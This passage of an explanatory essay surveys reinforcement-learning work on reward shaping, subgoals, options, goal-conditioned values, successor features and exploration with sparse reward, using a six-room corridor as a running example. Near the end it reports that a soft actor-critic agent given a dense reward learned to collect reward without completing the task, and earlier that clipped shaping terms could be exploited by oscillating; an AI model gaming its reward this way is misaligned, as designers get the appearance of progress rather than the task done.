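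In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues described a kind of bonus that is safe without this calculation, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the potentials of all the states after the first cancel out:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

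This holds if the potential is 0 at the end of an episode, or if the task never ends and the potentials stay within fixed limits. The total then depends only on the agent's starting state, so every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount and the best policy remains the best. The robot can't gain from moving back and forth because it loses on one step what it gains on the other.

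The ideal potential is the optimal value function. With the corridor's optimal values as potentials, every step to the right gives a total of 0, while stepping left from room 3 gives 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.154. The robot would learn which way to go from its first step. But if the designer already knew these values, the robot would have nothing left to learn.

### Goal-space planning

Lo, Roice and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models*, get an approximate version of this potential by planning over a few subgoals. Their method has four steps:

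1. For each subgoal g, the agent learns two numbers for every nearby state s. One is r(s, g), the discounted reward to expect on the way to g. The other is Γ(s, g), the discount on arrival, which is γᵏ if the agent is certain to arrive after k steps.
2. The agent calculates the value of each subgoal from the subgoals near it, using value iteration: v(g) = max over g′ of [r(g, g′) + Γ(g, g′)·v(g′)].
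3. It estimates the value of any other state in the same way, from the best nearby subgoal.
4. It uses these estimates as potentials while an ordinary model-free method learns the task.

For example, let room 3 be a subgoal in the corridor. The discounted reward from there to the end is 0.81, so v(3) = 0.81. Room 1 is two steps from room 3, which gives Γ = 0.81 and an estimated value of 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.656. This is the correct value, and the agent calculates it without predicting individual steps. The method therefore avoids the errors that build up when a model makes predictions from its own predictions.

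The subgoals only guide learning, so the agent doesn't have to travel through them. Once trained, it acts on its ordinary values and can take a shorter route if it has learned one. Lo and colleagues tested goal-space planning in a four-room maze and two versions of a game in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles, one with momentum and one without. In all three environments, it learned faster than the same model-free method alone. They also tried using the subgoal values directly as learning targets, but this was slower or led to a worse policy in each environment.

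With a neural network, the method at first converged to a poor policy, apparently because the shaping terms were sometimes ten times as large as the real rewards. Either multiplying these terms by 0.1 or clipping them to the range −1 to 1 solved the problem. Multiplying keeps the guarantee because 0.1Φ is also a potential. Clipping doesn't, because an agent could raise the potential by five units over five steps, gaining about 1 each time, then drop back in one step and lose only 1.

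Even unclipped shaping preserves only which policy is best, and doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it. In a maze with two routes to the goal, an agent given subgoals only on the slightly longer route settled on that route because it didn't explore enough to overcome their influence. The same subgoals became useful when Lo and colleagues put a lava pool with a large penalty on the shorter route. Agents with subgoals on the longer route then switched to it fastest, and agents with no subgoals on either route seemed to switch least.

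The accuracy of the local models matters too. Models trained for two passes through the data led the agent to a poor policy, but after four passes it reached the goal about ten times as fast. Lo and colleagues supplied the subgoals themselves and trained most of the models in advance, so the comparisons of learning speed leave out much of the work.

### Finding the subgoals

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) considers how an agent could discover which subgoals lead to its goal. In the paper's simplest example, a craftsman needs wood and stone to make a pickaxe, and only the pickaxe brings a reward. The agent first learns to collect wood and stone. It then deliberately obtains one of them, acts at random, and observes what else becomes possible. From many such trials, it works out which items depend on which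 others and prioritizes the subgoals that seem to matter most for the final goal.

Khorasani and colleagues report that their method needed less training than earlier methods in artificial tasks and in Minecraft. The agent discovers how items depend on each other, but the designer first gives it a list of the items that could matter.

### Subtasks that respect the reward

Sutton wants agents to create the candidate subgoals too. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) builds on the idea of an option. An option is a policy together with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk to the door and stop there". An agent can learn what reward an option brings and where it ends, then plan with it as if it were a single long action.

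Designers often train an option to reach some place as quickly as possible, whatever the cost on the way. A reward-respecting subtask instead keeps the original rewards and adds a value for the state in which the option stops:

z(s) = v(s) + (w̄ − w)·x(s)

Here x(s) is the strength of some feature of the state, w is the feature's current weight in the value estimate, and w̄ is a high weight it might have at another time. The second term is a bonus for stopping where the feature is strong. Without the bonus, the subtask would be much the same as the main task, so solving it would probably teach the agent nothing new. The bonus is useful only for features whose value changes. For example, a robot should practise getting to its charger because the charger becomes valuable whenever the battery runs low.

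Sutton and colleagues tested this in a maze of two rooms joined by a doorway. The direct way to the doorway crossed a field where every step gave a reward of −1. An option trained to take the shortest path crossed the field, while a reward-respecting option went around it. Planning with the reward-respecting option was much faster than planning with single steps alone. Planning with the shortest-path option was slower than with single steps alone, perhaps because it added a calculation in every state but was rarely part of a good route.

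The size of the bonus determines whether the option crosses the field or goes around it. Suppose the direct path takes eight steps, three of which give a reward of −1, and the path around takes 12. With γ = 0.99, arriving four steps earlier increases the discounted bonus by only about 3.7% of its full size, so crossing the field is worthwhile only if the bonus is more than about 80. In the experiment, the option went around with a bonus weight of 1 and straight through with a weight of 100.

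In a larger maze with some randomness in the agent's movements, planning with reward-respecting options was again the fastest of the methods tested. Planning with single steps eventually reached a slightly higher estimated value than the other methods, though Sutton and colleagues say this difference may not be significant. The options saved computation but did not improve the agent's final behaviour.

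Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines Sutton's plan for a complete agent of this kind. The OaK ("options and knowledge") agent would continually construct new features, set itself the subtask of attaining each one, learn an option for that subtask, learn a model of the option, and plan with the model. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that Sutton, speaking at MIT, compared this to a baby trying out its toys. He said he couldn't yet show large-scale examples, mainly because neural networks still can't reliably keep learning without forgetting or losing their ability to learn.

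MuZero and TD-MPC2 both learn a model and then plan with it, although Sutton said in a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that the field had no instances of this. Javed, Sutton's co-founder at Oak Lab, immediately limited the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent has discovered for itself. That version is easier to defend, though LEAP came fairly close to being a counterexample in 2019. It chose its own subgoals, but its designers fixed how many there were and how far apart.

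### Does Sutton concede that agents need goals?

Sutton still defines success by reward, as in the reward hypothesis, even when the agent has subtasks. When the agent plans, it uses an option only if the predicted reward plus the value of the resulting state is higher than for any alternative. A useless subtask wastes computation, but it doesn't change behavior if the agent's models and values are accurate.

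The subtasks nevertheless nearly pass the three tests for an explicit goal representation. Each one specifies a feature to attain, separately from the main reward. The agent can switch between learned options without further training, and the chosen option controls the agent's actions until that option ends. The agent must also practise something other than the main task, because a subtask without a bonus would add nothing.

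Sutton therefore accepts explicit goals as a practical tool for an agent that is much smaller than its world, without conceding that they are necessary in principle. In the two-room maze, planning with single steps also found the best policy, but more slowly.

Whether subgoals should respect the reward depends on what the reward measures. The field in Sutton's maze was something the agent should avoid, and ignoring it led to a useless option. The four-legged robot also faced large negative rewards on its way around the wall, but its designers cared only about where it ended up. Methods that tried to avoid those penalties never reached the goal, whereas LEAP succeeded because it scored each stage of the route only by how close the robot would get to the next subgoal.

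## Agents that take the goal as an input

LEAP could predict how close its robot would get to each subgoal because its value function took the subgoal as an input. Such a goal-conditioned value function, V(s, g), estimates the return from situation s when the agent is trying to reach goal g. Agents can also use these functions without planning. A goal-conditioned policy chooses an action from the same two inputs.

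### One value function for every destination

Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993) presented an early method for tasks in which the goal keeps changing. What the agent learned about one goal helped with others, and the method beat Q-learning, a standard way to learn action values without a model, in a moderately large artificial environment. The related paper *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* describes the reward in such tasks as positive for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else.

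Suppose any of the six rooms in the corridor can be the destination, and reaching it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The value is then V(s, g) = γᵏ⁻¹, where k is the number of steps from s to g. From room 3, going to room 6 is worth 0.81 and going to room 1 is worth 0.9. The table now has 30 entries instead of five, but each step can help fill in many of them. A step from room 3 to room 4 brings the agent closer to rooms 5 and 6 and takes it further from rooms 1 and 2, whichever room it was heading for.

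A table is impractical for the thousand-room building because it has a million pairs of rooms. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) used a neural network instead. One part of the network turns the state into a short list of numbers, another does the same for the goal, and the value is the inner product of the two lists (multiply matching entries and add the results). Training was about ten times faster when split into two stages. The first stage arranges known values in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and finds lists whose inner products reproduce the table. The second trains the network to produce those lists from the states and goals.

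In a four-room maze, fairly short lists were enough for near-optimal behaviour. Longer lists made the values more accurate but didn't improve the actions. In another test, the network trained only on goals in three of the rooms, but following its values also led to goals in the fourth. Its training had included positions in that room as states, and it shared features between states and goals. Because Schaul and colleagues gave the network correct values for its training goals, these tests show how values generalize across goals, not how quickly an agent can learn them from experience.

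### Learning which states follow which

An agent can learn something very close to V(s, g) without receiving any reward. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, do this in four steps:

1. Take a state and action from a recorded run, and pair them with a later state from the same run. Choose the delay at random, with long delays less likely.
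2. Pair the same state and action with a random state from the recordings.
3. Train a network f(s, a, g) to tell the genuine pairs from the random ones.
4. Train a policy to choose actions that make f high for a given goal.

With perfect training, the network's output is

f(s, a, g) = log(p(g | s, a)/p(g))

Here p(g | s, a) is the probability that a later state is g when the delay is chosen as in step 1, and p(g) is the share of g among the random states. Suppose that room 6 makes up 10% of the random states, 20% of the later states after a step right from room 3, and 5% of the later states after a step left. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, so f is 0.69 for right and −0.69 for left, and the agent steps right. Dividing by p(g) doesn't affect the choice, because p(g) is the same for both actions.

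Eysenbach and colleagues prove that p(g | s, a) is also an action value, for a reward equal to (1 − γ) times the probability that the next state is g. The problem therefore has a reward, although the agent never calculates it and the designer never has to write it down.

One weakness is that the recordings mix runs aimed at different goals. The 20% is how often the agent ended up in room 6 after stepping right, including when it was aiming for another room. Eysenbach and colleagues had to discard some examples to prove that each round of training improves the policy, apart from a small error. These were examples in which the agent would have acted very differently if it had been aiming for the state it reached. The main experiments kept them because discarding them could hurt performance in practice.

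CRL, the contrastive learning method that did well in the humanoid maze without temporal-difference learning, was also tested on a simulated robot arm. Given exact measurements of the arm and its surroundings, it was the only method tested that learned to move an object from one bin to another. Given camera images instead, it succeeded less than half the time on this task and on a pushing task, but the other methods made no progress on either.

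Its main limitation is that g must be a state to reach. An agent that should collect some objects and avoid others on its way needs a more general description of its task.

### Task vectors and successor features

One such description is a list of weights. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward for each step as

r = φ·w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

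The features φ record what happened on the step, and the weights w record what each feature is worth. For a given policy, the agent learns the successor features ψ(s, a), which are the discounted totals of each feature to expect after taking action a in state s. The value of the action is then

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w

In the corridor, each feature can record whether the agent has just entered a particular room. An agent that starts in room 3 and always steps right has successor features of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 for rooms 4, 5 and 6, and 0 for the others. If the only reward is 1 for entering room 6, the value is 0.81. If the reward moves to room 5 and doubles, the value is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, which the agent can calculate without any new experience.

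The new weights give the correct value of the old behaviour, but that behaviour may be bad under the new reward. If the reward moves to room 1, both actions in room 3 have a value of 0, because an agent that always steps right afterwards never reaches room 1. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that starting from another task's successor features speeds up learning, but concluded that a truly transferable representation must not depend on the best policy for one task.

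Barreto and colleagues solve this by storing successor features for several policies. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of them, a rule called generalised policy improvement. Suppose the agent has stored "always step right" and "always step left", and every entry into room 4 now gives a reward of 1. Either policy alone enters room 4 at most once. An agent that combines them steps right from room 3 and earns 1. In room 4, both actions have a value of 0.9, because the agent can step right and come back by stepping left, or the other way round. It keeps leaving and re-entering room 4, for a return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 5.26, which is the highest possible.

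The combined policy is never worse than any stored policy if the values are exact. Barreto and colleagues also limit how far it can fall short of the best policy for the new task. If the agent has stored optimal policies for earlier tasks, the loss is at most

2·φ_max·d/(1 − γ)

where φ_max is the greatest possible length of the feature vector and d is the distance from the new weights to the nearest earlier ones. With γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1 and d = 0.1, the bound is 2. That is a weak guarantee, but it does shrink as the agent learns tasks more like the new one.

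In a four-room world with three classes of object, Barreto and colleagues changed the value of each class every 20,000 steps, creating 250 tasks. Agents with successor features earned more than twice the average return of a method that reused whole policies, which earned about twice as much as Q-learning. In another experiment, a simulated arm with two joints trained on four target positions and also did well on eight others. But its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already supplied the quantities that the test tasks would depend on.

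Later methods learn a family of policies at once. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) gives every task vector z its own policy and splits the prediction of future states into two parts, F and B. F depends on the current state, the action and z, while B depends only on the future state. To find the vector for a new reward function, the agent averages B over many states, weighting each state by its reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the approach "pseudo reward-free" because it still needs task vectors during training. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a simpler "one-step" version.

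### When a task vector is a goal

The agent chooses actions using the weights w, which are separate from the successor features. New weights also redirect the agent without further learning, but only as far as its stored policies allow. If its only stored policy is "always step right", changing w can't send it from room 3 to room 1, so it fails the swapping test for that destination.

These weights are easier to set than TD-MPC2's task vector, which is learned during training and has no readable meaning. If the features have known meanings, a person can write the weights for a new task. The agent can also estimate the weights by fitting φ·w to the rewards it observes.

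Barreto and colleagues call the weight vector w "a generic way of representing a goal". That is fair when w has a 1 for entering room 6 and 0 for everything else, since it then describes an outcome. Weights of 0.7 for one class of object and −0.4 for another are more like a list of values. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* defines a goal in machine learning as a compact description paired with a function that measures progress towards it. Any w could qualify under this definition, with φ·w as the function. If a goal must describe an outcome, the list of values is instead a reward function that the agent takes as input. It gives much of the same flexibility, so the flexibility of goal-conditioned agents doesn't depend on their input being a goal in this stricter sense.

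### What a goal representation has to keep

A photograph is a poor description of a goal if half of it shows irrelevant details, such as posters on the wall. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) instead describes a goal by the number of steps needed to reach it from each state. In the corridor, the distances from rooms 1 to 6, in order, are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 when the goal is room 6, and 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1 when it is room 5.

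They prove that this list keeps enough information for an optimal policy. In the corridor, this is easy to see because the only 0 in each list marks the goal. The list also discards irrelevant detail. Two photographs that show the same ward with different posters get the same list, because the distance to the ward from any starting point is the same for both. This second result assumes that each photograph could have come from only one underlying state. If two wards looked identical, a photograph couldn't show which one the designer meant.

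Park and colleagues first tested the idea on Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button also switches its neighbours. They described each board by its true distance from 64 random boards. Agents learned faster and solved more puzzles with this description than with the original one. Both descriptions identified every board uniquely, and so contained the same information, which means the benefit came from the form of that information.

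True distances are rarely available, so the practical version learns them. It trains a goal-conditioned value function as the inner product of a state vector and a goal vector, then gives the goal vector to a separate policy. Across 13 simulated tasks with exact measurements, agents given these goal vectors succeeded in 41% of trials on average, compared with 34% for agents given the original goals. The largest gain was in a task with one cube, where success rose from 52% to 89%, but success at dribbling a ball with a four-legged robot fell from 47% to 31%. The learned goal vectors were also more robust to random noise that Park and colleagues added to the test goals.

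With camera images, the method was best or joint best on five of seven tasks but scored zero on two button puzzles. Agents that received the goal picture directly scored 22% and 65% on these puzzles. Their networks could compare the current picture with the goal picture from the first layer, whereas a separate goal description forces the network to process each picture on its own. When Park and colleagues made the agents that received the goal picture process the two pictures separately, those agents also scored zero.

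### Predicting the value is not enough to act

*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that a description of a goal can predict value exactly without helping the agent choose an action. From room 3, rooms 1 and 5 are both two steps away. The description "two steps away" gives the correct value for either, 0.9, but doesn't determine whether the agent should step left or right. The description "to the left" gives the correct action but not the value.

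Hyeon and colleagues call a description Z action-sufficient if, once the agent knows Z and its current state, the full goal G would tell it nothing more about the best action A. They measure the shortfall as

Δ = I(A; G | S, Z)

which is the information about the action that the full goal would add. If rooms 1 and 5 are equally likely goals and Z is "two steps away", the shortfall is one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

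This is consistent with the theorem about lists of distances. The lists for rooms 1 and 5 both have a 2 in third place, the distance to room 3, but they differ everywhere else. The complete list therefore preserves the direction that a single distance from the current room loses.

To test whether the shortfall matters, Hyeon and colleagues built a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent moves two cubes. The grid was small enough that they could calculate every quantity exactly. They compared many descriptions of the goal and found that success depended much more on how much information a description kept about actions than about values. A description that gave only the direction to the goal did well, while one that gave only the value did badly.

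The result matters for HIQL, the agent with a two-part policy, because its high-level policy gives the low-level policy a subgoal description learned from values. Hyeon and colleagues instead trained the description and the low-level policy together to predict actions. They prove that if the training actions come from an optimal policy, the shortfall is at most the difference between the prediction loss and its minimum. The table gives percentage success rates in simulated robot tasks. GCIQL is a standard method without subgoals.

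| Task | Description learned from values | Description learned from actions | GCIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26 | 42 | 69 |
| Three cubes | 16 | 41 | 30 |
| Four cubes | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| Everyday objects | 56 | 78 | 53 |
| Cubes, from camera images | 5 | 53 | 1 |

Learning from actions helped in every row, but on two cubes the agent without subgoals did best.

Giving the low-level policy complete subgoals, which lose no information, also worked poorly. The agent solved 27% of trials with two cubes and 23% with three. The high-level policy has to predict the subgoals it sends, and irrelevant detail makes them harder to predict. A useful subgoal description must therefore be easy to predict and contain enough information for the low-level policy to act on.

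### Combining goals

Abel and Ho point out that goals can be combined, as when someone wants to run a marathon and also avoid injury, but that good behaviours don't combine the same way. In their example, a rat may want to reach a big cheese and a small blue one, or the big cheese and a small pink one. Its best path bends to one side for the first goal and to the other side for the second. The average of the two paths leads straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones. A rat that wants all three has to combine the goals first and then work out a path.

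Goal-conditioned values make it easy to combine goals in some ways. If the robot in room 3 may go to either room 1 or room 6, it can compare 0.9 with 0.81 and choose room 1. *World Value Functions* (Nangue Tasse, Rosman and James, 2022) uses this idea to solve new tasks. Its agent learns the value of finishing an episode in each possible place. Given a new reward for each place, the agent adjusts the values and picks the best destination. In a four-room maze, it could go to the nearest doorway or to the bottom of the maze without further learning.

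Visiting both rooms takes more calculation. Going from room 3 to room 1 and then to room 6 takes seven steps, and the value of arriving is

γ·V(3, 1)·V(1, 6) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.656 = 0.53

The reverse order takes eight steps and is worth 0.48, so the robot should visit room 1 first. Both orders include the five steps between rooms 1 and 6, so V(3, 1) and V(3, 6) are enough to choose the order, but the value of the whole trip also depends on that distance. Like the rat, the robot has to work out a new route for the combined goal, but it can build that route from values it already has.

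### What competence at many goals reveals

Values for many goals also contain information about what actions do. Suppose an action in room 3 gives no immediate reward and is worth 0.81 when the goal is room 6. The next room must then be worth 0.81/0.9 = 0.9, and only room 4 has that value. When the next room depends on chance, each goal gives one equation, and solving the equations together gives the probability of each next room. Nangue Tasse and colleagues used this method to recover most of the moves in their maze from values an agent had learned without a model. Inaccurate values caused the mistakes, which were fixed by using only nearby states and goals.

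In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result that uses only the agent's choices, not its values. They were responding to an old question in AI, whether intelligent behaviour requires an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it doesn't, because the world is its own best model.

In their setting, a goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must be competent at all of them, meaning that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem concerns P, the probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices for different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

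|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The experimenter gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which it pursues. For example, suppose the experimenter wants to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. One option is to press a red button, then push the door 50 times and have it open at most k times. The other is to press a blue button, then push the door 50 times and have it open more than k times. The robot's first action shows which option it has chosen. If it switches from blue to red when k reaches about 25, the door probably opens about half the time.

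Each option in this example has 51 subgoals. With P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound is

√(0.5/(50 × 0.9)) = 0.105

so the estimate lies between about 0.395 and 0.605. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate gives the same bound if it maintains that rate for goals with 451 subgoals. Rare events can escape notice. With P = 0.01 and the original n and δ, the error can be as large as 0.021, twice the probability itself.

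Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

### Why short-sighted agents escape

The theorem gives no useful bound for n = 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could give one. An agent that pursues only goals it can achieve with its next action has to know which action is most likely to work, but it doesn't need the probabilities. If it pushes the door instead of pulling it, the chances of success could be 0.9 for pushing and 0.2 for pulling, or 0.02 and 0.01. A goal with several steps can make the agent weigh a likely event against an unlikely one, so its choices depend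 on how likely each event is.

The theorem also assumes a world with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe, and transition probabilities that don't change. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible damage, and its policy must be deterministic. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to policies that involve chance and to partly hidden worlds, and requires competence at fewer goals. In some hidden worlds, the transition probabilities still can't be recovered from the agent's policy. For example, if every state looks the same to the agent, its best policy may not depend on them.

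### What the theorem leaves open

An agent may not use the model that someone can recover from its policy. An enormous table listing the best action for every state and goal would satisfy the theorem without predicting anything, like the noughts-and-crosses player that looks up its moves. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes the model, not that the agent plans with it. The theorem also doesn't rule out model-free training, though it implies that such training must produce a policy that contains the same information.

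The theorem also can't show that an agent needs explicit goals, because it starts from an agent that already takes them as input. It implies little about an agent with one fixed task. In the corridor, the best policy for reaching room 6 is to step right in every room, whether each step always succeeds or succeeds only 60% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. Someone who saw only that policy couldn't infer the success rate, and the robot could follow the policy without that information.

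## Learning when reward is rare

A robot that always steps right in the corridor needs no goal or success rates, but it first has to learn to step right. It can't learn this from reward until it has entered room 6 at least once.

Suppose the robot starts in room 1 and all its value estimates are 0. Each step brings a reward of 0 and leads to a room with an estimated value of 0, so the update leaves every estimate unchanged. The two actions always tie, so the robot chooses between them at random. It takes 30 steps on average to reach room 6, although the shortest route takes five.

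Other worlds punish random choice much more heavily. Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, describes a row of n states in which one action leads forward and, from every state except the first, another leads all the way back to the start. Solving Koenig's equations for a random walk gives an average of

3·2^(n−2) − 2

steps to the goal. That is 46 steps for six states and 786,430 for 20. Replaying old experience doesn't help before the first success, because all of it contains the same zeros.

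### The same task with different numbers

Whitehead showed in 1991 that learning from a single reward at the goal can take exponential time. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, traced the problem to how researchers represented the task. The designer can fix it by giving a reward of −1 for every action and starting all values at 0, or by keeping the single reward of 1 at the goal and starting all action values at 1. Both changes leave the shortest route as the best policy.

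With either modification, the action values start to change at the first step. With starting values of 1 and γ = 0.9, the robot's first step right from room 1 lowers the value of that action to 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Actions it hasn't tried still have a value of 1, so it prefers them. In Koenig's row of six states, an agent that receives a reward of −1 per action reaches the goal in 21 steps even if it breaks every tie by going back.

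With either change, the number of steps grows at most in proportion to n³. Koenig and Simmons prove in *Exploration with and without a Map* that no method that has to learn what actions do by trying them can improve on this growth rate in every world. In one of their examples, any such method may need 1,330 steps to cross 20 states. A learned model still helps in some worlds. In another example, with 101 states, the agent without a model can need 62,475 steps, while one that uses a model to return to untried actions needs at most 3,974.

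Rare reward is therefore not in itself a reason to give an agent an explicit goal. But these results assume that actions have predictable outcomes. When chance is involved, a run of bad luck can make a good action look so poor that a greedy agent never tries it again. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, a list of later results, credits Kearns and Singh with a polynomial guarantee for a class of worlds that involve chance. It credits Brafman and Tennenholtz with the same result, which they reached by adding uncertainty to the observed rewards.

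### Curiosity bonuses

Optimistic starting values are hard to maintain in a neural network, because training on familiar states also changes the values of states the agent has never seen. Designers often add a novelty bonus to the reward instead. A simple version adds α/√N on each visit to a state, where N is the number of visits so far. With α = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth.

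An agent rarely sees exactly the same camera image twice, so it needs a substitute for counting how often it has seen each one. Random network distillation trains one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The imitation error is usually larger for unfamiliar images, and the agent receives that error as its bonus. Bonuses based on approximate counts worked well in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very few rewards.

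The value function can lag behind these bonuses as they shrink. After a hundred visits to room 5, the bonus there has fallen to 0.1, but the values of the rooms leading to it may still reflect the original bonus of 1. Guo and Brunskill (2019) point out that the agent has to wait for its estimates to catch up each time a bonus changes. They propose training a goal-conditioned policy and sending the agent directly to states it is uncertain about.

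A bonus for prediction errors can also attract an agent to things it will never learn to predict, such as random noise on a screen. One remedy is to reward a fall in the error instead of the error itself.

### Storing a failure as a success

Seeking novelty helps little when there are far too many new states to visit. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a row of n bits. The agent flips one bit per step and has to turn a random starting row into a random target row within n steps. It receives a reward of −1 on every step until it succeeds.

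The task already uses the penalty that Koenig and Simmons recommend, but 50 bits have 2⁵⁰ arrangements, or about 1.1 quadrillion. The agent visits at most 51 of them in one attempt. Until it learns to use the target, each attempt has at most a one in 22 trillion chance of success.

Hindsight relabelling lets the agent learn from failures. Suppose the agent starts from 000 with the target 111 and produces 100, 101 and 001. It stores this attempt as a failure to reach 111, then stores it again as if the target had been 001. In the second copy, the last flip counts as a success. This is legitimate because the target affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do.

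Standard DQN solved the task only up to 13 bits, while DQN with relabelling easily solved it up to 50. The agent can't have visited more than a tiny fraction of the possible targets, but the rule is simply to flip any bit that differs from the target. A network that receives both rows can learn this rule from the targets the agent reaches and apply it to the rest.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target out of reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. DDPG, a standard method, solved none of these tasks from success-or-failure rewards. Adding a count-based bonus brought some progress, but only on sliding. With relabelling, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly. Relabelling worked best when the substitute targets were positions that the object reached later in the same attempt, with four or eight targets for each stored step.

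They then kept the target the same in every attempt, which made the task an ordinary one with a fixed reward function. Relabelling still helped greatly, though the agent learned faster when the target varied between attempts. So practising for many goals can be worthwhile even when the designer cares about only one.

Surprisingly, neither version of DDPG solved any of the tasks when rewards were based on the object's distance from the target. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, apparently because early, clumsy pushes moved the box the wrong way and brought penalties.

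Hindsight relabelling requires somebody to supply a rule for success, not just a reward number, so that the training program can work out what reward the agent would have received for any substitute target. *Hindsight Expectation Maximization for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the success of hindsight relabelling fell sharply as the number of dimensions grew in a continuous task that required moving a point to a target. Vazaios et al. (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, combined the method with AlphaZero's search and found that too little relabelling left the agent struggling with rare rewards, while too much made learning unstable.

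### Aiming only at the hardest goal

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) trained an agent with contrastive learning, a method that learns which states tend to follow others. They gave it the same difficult goal in every attempt, rather than starting with easier ones. The agent received an observation of the goal state but no rewards, demonstrations or subgoals.

Three of the four tasks used a simulated robot arm, and the fourth was a spiral maze. Random actions never solved any of them.

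| Task | Random attempts, all unsuccessful | Average attempts to first success with a single goal |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Go through a spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

In the block task, the agent first learned to move its hand, then to push the block, then to lift it, and then to put it in the other bin. The earlier skills appeared before the agent had ever succeeded at the task. It also did things with no obvious use, such as flipping the lid over or knocking the peg against the box. Once it could reach the goal reliably, it explored less. Agents that started from different random settings found different solutions. One pushed the block against the wall of the bin and flicked it out, while another picked it up and dropped it gently.

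Liu and colleagues compared this agent with several others:

- Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method without contrastive learning, received a reward of 1 near the goal and 0 elsewhere.
- Another version of SAC received the same rewards and used hindsight relabelling.
- A third version received dense rewards. These measured distance to the goal in the maze and followed a hand-designed formula in the robot tasks.
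- RIS, a method that sets itself subgoals halfway to the final goal, also had to learn from the single hard goal.

These agents rarely reached the goal, except for RIS in the maze. The third SAC agent's dense reward rose during training, so it was learning to collect reward without completing the task. Contrastive learning also did worse with a range of easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people than with the hard goal alone.

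The goal alone doesn't explain the result, because RIS had the same goal. The agent aimed at one hard goal while collecting experience, but its policy then trained on many other states as goals, much as in hindsight relabelling. When Liu and colleagues trained the policy on the hard goal alone, performance fell.

They admitted that they lacked "a clear theoretical understanding" of why the method worked. One clue was that it stopped working well when a single network evaluated state, action and goal together instead of turning the goal into its own list of numbers. In another experiment, they gave the agent an unreachable goal in a maze. The agent seemed to head for the goal, then got stuck and left much of the maze unexplored.

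### Where the exploration comes from

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation. Contrastive learning gives each state s a list of numbers ψ(s). Under an assumption about how training aligns these lists, Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the policy maximises the discounted total of a hidden reward:

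r(s) = ψ(s)·ψ(g)

This inner product measures how similar a state looks to the goal g, according to what the agent has learned so far. At first nearly all states have similar lists, so they all look rather like the goal. Training then has to tell the visited states apart. Because the lists have a fixed length, training removes whatever the visited states all share with the goal, since this doesn't help distinguish them. Their similarity to the goal falls towards 0, and the agent moves on to states that still look like the goal. Once it reaches the goal, training makes the states along the successful route look more like the goal, and the agent begins to repeat that route.

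The process resembles optimistic starting values, in that unexplored places look good until the agent has visited them and found nothing. Here, though, no designer has to set the optimism, which comes from the goal's list of numbers and how training changes the other lists.

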